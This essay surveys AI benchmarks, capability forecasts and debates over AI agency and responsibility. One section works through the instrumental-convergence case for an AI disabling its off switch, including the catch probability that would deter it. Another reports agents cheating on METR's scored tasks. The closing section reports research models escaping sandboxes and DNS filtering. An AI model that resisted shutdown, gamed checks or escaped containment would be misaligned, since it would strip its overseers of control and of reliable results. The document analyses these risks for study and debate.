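Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer.

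In the launch results of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model. But their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions they answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, were 64 and 81 percent. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would have rated them equal.

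More capable models have not consistently solved this problem. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second for overall ability but measured its hallucination rate at 59 percent. In October the firm had reported rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The low figures show that guessing is avoidable in language models, although critics sometimes suggest otherwise.

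The hallucination rate covers only questions the model fails to answer correctly, so a model that answered 90 percent of questions correctly and had a rate of 59 percent would be wrong on about 6 percent of all questions. In ordinary work, a model can also often look things up. But someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a legal deadline usually can't tell whether the answer is a guess, so a high hallucination rate is dangerous for that person.

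### Open problems with machine-checked proofs

The best evidence against contamination comes from previously unsolved problems, which have no answer key for a model to memorize. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 such problems in mathematics. Todd, who had forecast much slower progress, admits that he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights.

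Many of these results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step as code, and a program accepts it only if each step follows logically from what came before, whether a person or a machine wrote it. People still have to confirm that the code states the intended problem. The Xena Project, which promotes this kind of mathematics, found computer-checkable proof code for about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version followed within a day.

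The value of such checking became clear a day after OpenAI posted the 722 manuscripts, when it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent. That is impressive for unsolved problems, but anyone who looks only at the successes will overestimate how often the model succeeds.

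On September 1, 2026, about a month before OpenAI posted its manuscripts, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each problem is written in Lean, and a system earns credit only if it proves or disproves the statement within a fixed budget.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read, unless "rearranging" is defined so broadly that it also covers what mathematicians do. They are weaker evidence of ability in ordinary work, where there is seldom a program that can reject every bad answer. A model that gets 91 percent of mathematics problems wrong can still be useful if a checker reliably identifies its correct answers, but nobody has such a checker for legal advice or a care plan. Mathematicians seem to find the systems useful.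 Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### The same score as a warning and as an advertisement

Raji and colleagues pay particular attention to how companies use scores. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten human performance on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better. An average score can also hide failures that affect particular groups. Commercial face recognition systems scored well overall but worked much less well for some groups than for others, partly because the benchmarks contained too few of their faces.

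Journalists often help advertise new models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) described Claude Fable 5.2's results as "potentially industry-changing" less than an hour after Anthropic announced the model. By then, nobody except the company's early testers could have learned much about how the model performs at work.

Safety researchers use the same numbers to argue that society needs to prepare. Mazeika and colleagues reason that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have the general cognitive skills to learn new jobs too, so progress on their index would be a sign of abilities much broader than those needed for freelance projects. Raji and her colleagues reject this inference from a finite test to general ability. It is more plausible for this index than for GLUE because the projects are so varied, but the index excludes work with clients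 and colleagues, which may require different skills. Safety researchers do not always favour high scores. The Center for AI Safety helped publish the score of 2.5 percent when companies were already advertising AI agents as capable workers.

The two communities can accept the same score and still draw different conclusions, because they need to know different things. Knowing that a system can sometimes do something is often enough to judge whether it could be dangerous. A criminal who uses AI to look for flaws in a bank's software can discard ninety failed attempts and use the one that worked. But we need to know how often a system fails, how badly, and for whom to judge whether a hospital or a welfare office should rely on it. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, writes that 80 percent accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which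 wild mushrooms to eat.

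## Timelines and the extension of trends into the future

Unlike benchmark scores, timelines concern systems that nobody has built yet. Most arguments for short timelines extrapolate from a trend. They depend on three claims being true, namely that some measure of ability has grown steadily for years, that the causes of this growth will continue, and that the measure is a guide to an ability that matters. If all three are true, extending the trend shows roughly when AI will cross a threshold, such as doing a month of a programmer's work unaided.

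Any part of an argument that extends a trend into the future can fail. A child may grow six centimetres a year for eight years, but the causes of growth eventually stop, so extending that line wrongly predicts an adult more than three metres tall. A school's exam results may improve every year because the teachers get better at preparing pupils for the exam, without the pupils learning more.

The trend forecasters cite most often comes from METR, an evaluation organisation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

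### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR has since enlarged the task set to 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task might be to write a single function or to train an image classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

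To find the human time for a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, typically about four times in all. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

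An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. α is higher for more capable agents, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β).

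Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated the best public models of early 2026 could complete tasks of about 12 hours with 50 percent success and tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. On a curve through those two points, a model would complete about 72 percent of three-hour tasks and 39 percent of 24-hour tasks. The much shorter 80 percent figure therefore matters more to an employer who needs dependable work.

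METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. People often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

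### From a doubling time to a date

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

*H* × 2^(*m*/*d*).

A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 8 hours after 21 months. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 38 hours in the same time. The horizon reaches a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in a little over four years on the slower trend and in two and a half years on the faster one.

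The trend has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 4 hours 50 minutes (discussed with a METR researcher in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

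*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 with a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

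### How far the measurements can be wrong

The error bars on these figures are very wide. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR reviewed runs on these long tasks that the scoring programs had counted as successes, it judged at least 16 percent illegitimate. The human times also contain errors. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for them might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

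These errors appear to have a modest effect on the forecast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when models reach any given horizon by only about four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

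The choice of tasks affects the length of the time horizon much more than its growth rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to a different set of machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, but its horizon for Opus 4.6 was 38 hours instead of 12. That analysis is weaker evidence than METR's because a language model estimated the human times. METR also found similar growth rates in other fields, but very different horizons. Human time is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI struggles with some simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, yet can do in moments other things that would take people extremely long.

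Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so it is unclear what it means to say that ability itself grows exponentially.

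Lewis is right about the word "exponentially", but a forecast doesn't require equal units. If the threshold is a 167-hour task, the horizon in hours only has to keep following the trend line. Unequal units do give us less reason to expect that it will, since the next stretch may be harder than the last. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth observed so far.

### Whether the causes of growth will last

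The scaling laws for pre-training are one reason to expect further progress, but much of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth of about ten times a year would not last. Companies can increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of their computing budget, but not once it is a large part. The essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet, but the reasoning is sound and the predicted period isn't over.

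Progress could also outpace a straight extrapolation of past trends if AI's growing role in AI research means that better models produce better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the company's models were speeding up its own work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

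Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. It would be a mistake to base a predicted date on this evidence, but someone who assumes that progress must soon slow down needs to account for it.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

The extrapolation is probably weakest where it moves from METR's tasks to other work. The tasks are self-contained and precisely described, and for most of its history METR's set included only work that a program could score. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. In METR's follow-up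 work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

The November update included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

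Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between the trend and real work is enormous, based on data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He converted scores on a general index of ability into METR-style hours and estimated that the best model on September 1, 2026 should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. The figure for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted.

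One reply is that the 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction, not a measurement by METR. Another is that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and it has not published comparable data. A third is that some requests in real work may be impossible. If 15 percent of them are, an agent must succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and this alone would greatly shorten its horizon.

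Even the 133-fold gap that Naam found for OpenAI amounts to about seven doublings, or a little over two years at the current pace. If the horizon for ordinary work grows as fast as METR's, a gap of that size would delay reaching a threshold but not prevent it. Naam's claim that this horizon is growing slowly therefore matters more than the ratio. The claim so far rests on a few months of data from one company, but it concerns the work people actually want done, and more data of this kind would do more to settle the argument than another set of coding tasks.

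### Cotra's estimate and the AI 2027 scenario

Forecasters extended trends in computing power before they had a trend in agents to extend. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, using several quantities from biology for comparison. These ranged from the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations, to all the computation performed by nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She weighted each comparison, then projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how much more efficient algorithms would become and how much companies would spend. The median date was around 2050.

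The estimates of computation differed by a factor of 10¹⁷, so Cotra's forecast depended heavily on how she weighted them. In 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten had suspected forecasters of favouring early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI. The commenter now thinks the bias went the other way, but admits that such suspicions are hard to disprove.

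Cotra, who now works at METR, has repeatedly had to revise her forecasts toward faster progress. In January 2026 she predicted a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high estimate. By March she thought this was far too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed more than 100 hours. The time horizon of one working week that METR reported in November matches her high estimate from January and is well below her March guess, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

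Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much for very long tasks. A team can divide a year-long software project into pieces, unlike a one-hour debugging problem, which one person has to hold in mind as a whole. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by dividing the work. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

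*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed story about the near future. In it, AI agents take over most programming in early 2027, then speed up AI research until superhuman systems exist by the end of the year. In one ending these systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other a slowdown lets people keep control.

The authors expected the doubling time of the horizon to keep shrinking, which greatly affects the forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the forecast horizon would become infinite in a little over three years. No real quantity can become infinite, but a curve of this kind can pass any finite threshold very soon.

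The *AI 2027* scenario at first looked too fast. In August 2025, people replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that it implied an 80 percent time horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. That December the *AI 2027* team published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had. Progress then picked up, and Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The team had presented the scenario as their single most likely sequence of events, and their median dates were later.

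### How the forecasts fared

The best test of forecasters from before ChatGPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In 2025 the institute reviewed the questions that had been resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, on average, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6 percent. AI won gold in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI achieved on three well-known benchmarks, and superforecasters again gave lower ones than specialists. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

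Todd found the same pattern in forecasts from the following years. He had predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. The best score passed that level a year early. Most forecasters expected an 80 percent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

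Part of Todd's explanation is that people think about progress in the wrong units. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, but many forecasters would expect 10 percent to be followed by 12. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

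Some forecasts were too optimistic. In early 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought an eight-hour horizon was plausible by that August, but GPT-5's was about two and a quarter hours. Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Todd says that their predictions for the next six months usually came true within six to eighteen months. People who dismissed the benchmark forecasts as hype were wrong about the benchmarks, but most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by 2026.

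### From capability to catastrophe

The tournament gives little support to the idea that people who foresaw AI's progress are also right about its dangers. The institute's review found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how much risk they expected. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent.

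A forecast of catastrophe depends on AI capabilities, but also on what goals the machines have and how well people respond. A good record of predicting test scores is very little evidence that a forecaster can predict either of these. Forecasts of extinction also can't be scored in the usual way, because nobody would be alive to record that one was correct.

Still, forecasters who were badly wrong about capability should reconsider any estimate of risk that relied on it. Suppose someone gave a 10 percent chance that AI would become powerful enough to cause extinction this century, and a 4 percent chance that it would cause extinction if it did. The overall risk is 0.4 percent. If recent progress leads this person to raise the first number to 50 percent, the risk becomes 2 percent, five times as high. But for someone who already gave 90 percent to powerful AI, and had a low estimate only because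 control seemed easy, raising that number to 100 percent would increase the risk by only a ninth. How much a forecast should change in light of the tournament's errors therefore depends on why the forecaster expected little danger.

### What to do with five years or fifty

A long timeline by itself does not justify ignoring advanced AI. If the chance of dangerous AI arriving is the same every year, a median arrival date five years away means a 75 percent chance that it arrives within ten years, and a median fifty years away still means a 13 percent chance. In the earlier invented example, a chance above 1 percent was enough to make preventing catastrophe the top priority. The date matters more for deciding how to respond to the danger.

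If dangerous AI systems are five years away, a safety researcher has good reason to work on methods that apply to existing kinds of models, such as monitoring agents and restricting what they can access. A student starting a doctorate on the foundations of machine goals might finish too late to help. Slowing development also becomes attractive, because one extra year would add a fifth to the time available. If those systems are fifty years away, basic theory and training new researchers look much better, and a pause today might protect nobody, since the dangerous systems could work differently from the ones it stopped.

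For an ethics researcher, a fifty-year timeline means that hiring programs and welfare formulas will affect people for decades before anything like superintelligence exists. Laws, courts and professional standards have time to adapt, but harm accumulates until they do. Ethics work would still matter on a five-year timeline, because a few companies may soon control systems that do much of the world's work, and questions about who owns those systems and who can hold the owners to account would need answers quickly. A researcher who cares mostly about concentrated power may find a short timeline more alarming than a long one.

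Acting on the wrong timeline is harmful whether it is too short or too long. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast their view with *AI 2027* and explain why a middle ground is hard to find. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and they want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They think restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Someone with a five-year timeline may accept this to keep control, while someone with a fifty-year timeline sees it as serious harm done to prevent a distant danger. Rules that require outside testing and accident reporting are easier to agree on because they would be useful on either timeline.

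## AI as a tool or as an agent, and who answers for the harm

People who agree on when more powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will be a tool or an agent that pursues its own goals. In one survey, AI experts' views fell into a "tool" cluster and an "agent" cluster. Many ethics researchers worry that describing AI as an agent lets companies escape blame for their products, while many safety researchers worry that people who think of AI as a tool will be unprepared for a system that works against them.

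In the tool framing, an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour results from the decisions of the people who build, sell and use it, and those people answer for any harm. In the agent framing, people predict what a capable system will do by asking what result it is working towards and which steps would achieve it, including steps nobody asked for. Defined this way, the framings are compatible, because one is mainly about responsibility and the other mainly about prediction. They conflict when people add that makers control everything their tools do, or that an agent takes over some of its makers' responsibility.

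### Goals and responsibility

A chess program behaves as if it wants to win. It is harder to say whether it has goals in a richer sense. On one account, something inside the system has to represent the desired result and steer the system's choices towards it. On a more demanding account, the result also has to matter to the system, which may require consciousness.

Being responsible is different from having goals. We normally blame people only if they could understand the reasons against what they did, so we don't blame a cat for stalking a bird, even though it has a goal. Legal responsibility depends on the law, and a court can fine a company though few people think companies have minds.

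People arguing about AI often treat one of these ideas as if it implied another. A chess program without desires can beat its programmers with a move they never considered, so a language model's lack of real desires doesn't mean it will do only what its makers intended. Similarly, we hold an owner responsible when their dog bites someone, even though the dog acted on its own, so a company hoping to avoid blame has to do more than explain that its system acted on its own.

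### Bryson's case for treating robots as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson took the tool view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), arguing that people should regard robots, including software assistants, as servants they own. She means that something can be a servant without being a person, and she is not defending the ownership of people. People design, build and operate robots, and they determine a robot's goals either directly or by choosing how it will learn.

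Bryson assigns blame for harm caused by AI as people ordinarily do for tools. The operator is normally at fault, but can sue the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. She sees no more reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun than from a dishwasher. At the time, some government-funded robotics professors were suggesting that robots might make more ethical decisions than humans in some battles. She argues that blaming such a robot would be like blaming only the privates for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a US military prison in Iraq, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command.

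She also describes an unstaffed railway station where a train failed to make its scheduled stop early one Sunday, and nobody was there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. By automating the station, the railway company had saved on wages and limited its responsibility to passengers to what a machine could do. Automation weakened accountability here even though nobody mistook a ticket machine for a person, so calling the machine a tool would not have helped the passengers.

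Bryson calls a robot "an agent, an actor" and accepts that an autonomous one has its own motivational structure, but she denies that it is a moral agent. Her weakest premise is that "We determine their goals and behaviour." This is true if it only means that people set up the process by which a system learns. But developers who train a neural network choose what to reward and then have to find out what the network has learned, so they may neither know nor control its goals. This matters a great deal for whether the system is safe, but it makes little difference to the developers' responsibility, since releasing something they don't fully control can be negligent.

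### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the software's protection against stalling. One of them raised the nose, which makes a stall worse. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading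 became valid again and the warning returned.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors and gave much less prominence to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbus planes, which gave them little practice at flying by hand. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had met that standard, so under those rules only the crew could have failed.

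Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and managers had let a problem with clogged filters continue for weeks. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that the car's own safety features were disabled when Uber's system was driving.

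Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and partly because the technicians could not have seen the fault. Her examples show that moral crumple zones exist, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the problem is. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

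These accidents complicate the claim that companies escape blame by calling their systems agents. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the makers benefited from the belief that the machine had worked and the people had failed. Bryson's default rule, that damage done by a tool is the operator's fault, could encourage that belief if nobody looked further. Her comparison with Abu Ghraib is a better guide, because it directs attention to the people who created the conditions the operator had to act in.

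### Large models as cultural and social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) have another reason to object to describing AI models as agents. They compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use and reorganize information that other people have produced. A language model compresses an enormous body of writing, much as a price compresses knowledge about production and demand into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

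Farrell and colleagues see a chatbot's personality as a convenient fiction. They call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit, because people have always used imaginary agents to pass on information. Real agents, in their view, perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day, but they think current systems are very far from it and that making large models bigger won't help.

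Their main complaint is that talk of superintelligent agents distracts people from more useful questions, such as whether large models will make culture more uniform and how the profit will be divided between the models' owners and the people whose work the models use. Earlier technologies of this kind also did harm, and people had to work to create the institutions that limited it, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi go further and call it a "category error" to regard large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own.

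The comparison with markets and bureaucracies explains much about where a model's abilities come from, but it doesn't show that AI systems can't behave like agents. A company is also a social institution, and often the easiest way to predict its behavior is to ask what would increase its profits. The comparison also fits a model answering questions better than one connected to a computer through scaffolding. Unlike a library catalogue, such a system can read the error message when a command fails and try another command.

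### Instrumental goals

The case for treating advanced AI as an agent relies heavily on the idea of an instrumental goal, which is a goal worth pursuing because it helps achieve another. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share the instrumental goals of protecting themselves, acquiring resources, improving their own abilities and keeping their goals from changing. Nick Bostrom later developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. The thesis supports Häggström's claim that a capable machine would probably resist being switched off whatever its goal.

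The reasoning doesn't require the machine to fear death. Suppose a system values completing a task at 1 and everything else at 0. If it keeps running, it has a 90 percent chance of completing the task, but there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.9. A system that simply chooses the higher number will disable the switch.

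The system's developers could subtract 0.5 from its score whenever they catch it tampering. If the chance of catching it is *p*, tampering gives an expected score of 0.9 − 0.5*p*, which is higher than 0.72 unless *p* is at least 36 percent. The penalty therefore deters tampering only if the system estimates its chance of being caught to be above that level.

This argument holds only if the system knows about the switch, can disable it, and chooses its actions by comparing their expected results. The system's goal must also not include remaining under human control, and developers might be able to train it to include that. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted, which is some evidence that current models don't pursue goals as steadily as the argument assumes.

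Farrell and Shalizi make a related criticism. They say that much of the internal debate about AI starts from strategic competition among ideally rational agents, whereas the economist Herbert Simon emphasized that real decision-makers usually settle for a solution that is good enough. An AI system might well do the same, but the first good enough plan it finds could include disabling a switch. The criticism therefore makes that behaviour less certain but doesn't rule it out.

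### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way to discuss a machine's goals without first settling what the machine is made of or whether it has experiences. You could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the electricity through its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, then work out the best move. If this approach gives good predictions that no other practical method could, we have a good reason to use it, even if the machine feels nothing.

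Bryson attributes to Dennett a moral version of the idea, that if something appears to act intentionally, it is safer to grant it the rights of an agent than to risk mistreating a sentient being. She replies that this caution also has drawbacks, because people may waste time and money on machines and excuse the institutions that use them. Her reply is reasonable as an argument about rights, but it doesn't refute the predictive argument, because a security engineer can assume that a program will look for a way around a firewall without granting the program any rights.

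The stance can also mislead, especially with systems that talk, because a chatbot's explanation of what it wants may be a poor guide to what it will do. A better test is whether the supposed goal predicts behaviour in new situations. If a system tries another route to a result when one is blocked, that is much stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than its statement that it wants the result.

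### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, tried to take agency seriously without excusing anyone. They presented the paper at the AI ethics conference FAccT and drew on both the critics of AI hype and the research on scaling laws. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases with four characteristics:

- underspecification, or how far the system can achieve a goal without anyone telling it how;
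- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal.

A person who uses a search engine to review the research on a subject chooses the queries, reads the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system receives only the topic and does the rest itself, so the person no longer decides which papers are relevant. A factory robot may run for a long time without an operator, but it has little agency in this sense because it only does a fixed job inside the factory.

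None of the four characteristics requires consciousness or moral agency. Chan and colleagues agree with critics that talk of AI agency can hide the work of human developers and poorly paid data workers, but they draw the opposite conclusion, because people who assume that AI cannot have agency won't notice when they are handing over their own. They also insist that agentic systems don't shift any moral responsibility away from humans. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee chose what to do. Unlike an employee, an AI system presumably can't share the blame, which leaves the people in charge with more responsibility.

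Many of the harms that concern Chan and colleagues are familiar from AI ethics. A recommendation system that learns to maximize engagement over a long period has an incentive to change what its users want, because people with some preferences are easier to keep watching. The combined effect on millions of people is significant, even if each recommendation seems trivial. More agentic systems could also concentrate power in their owners' hands. Some ethics researchers have since proposed banning fully autonomous agents, which would make little sense if they thought such systems were impossible.

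Chan and colleagues considered the objection that unreliable systems would never be widely used, and answered that hype and competition would probably lead companies and armies to deploy them anyway. They predicted both that AI will become more agentic and that institutions will trust it before it works properly, which combines the beliefs behind two rival sets of priorities. Their position also shows that a researcher can change her mind about agency and keep the same view of who is accountable.

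### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model had found a gap in the DNS filtering of a restricted training environment. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and filtering it is one way to stop a program from reaching the internet. OpenAI had also paused some training in August after a separate incident, in which an unreleased model got out of its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

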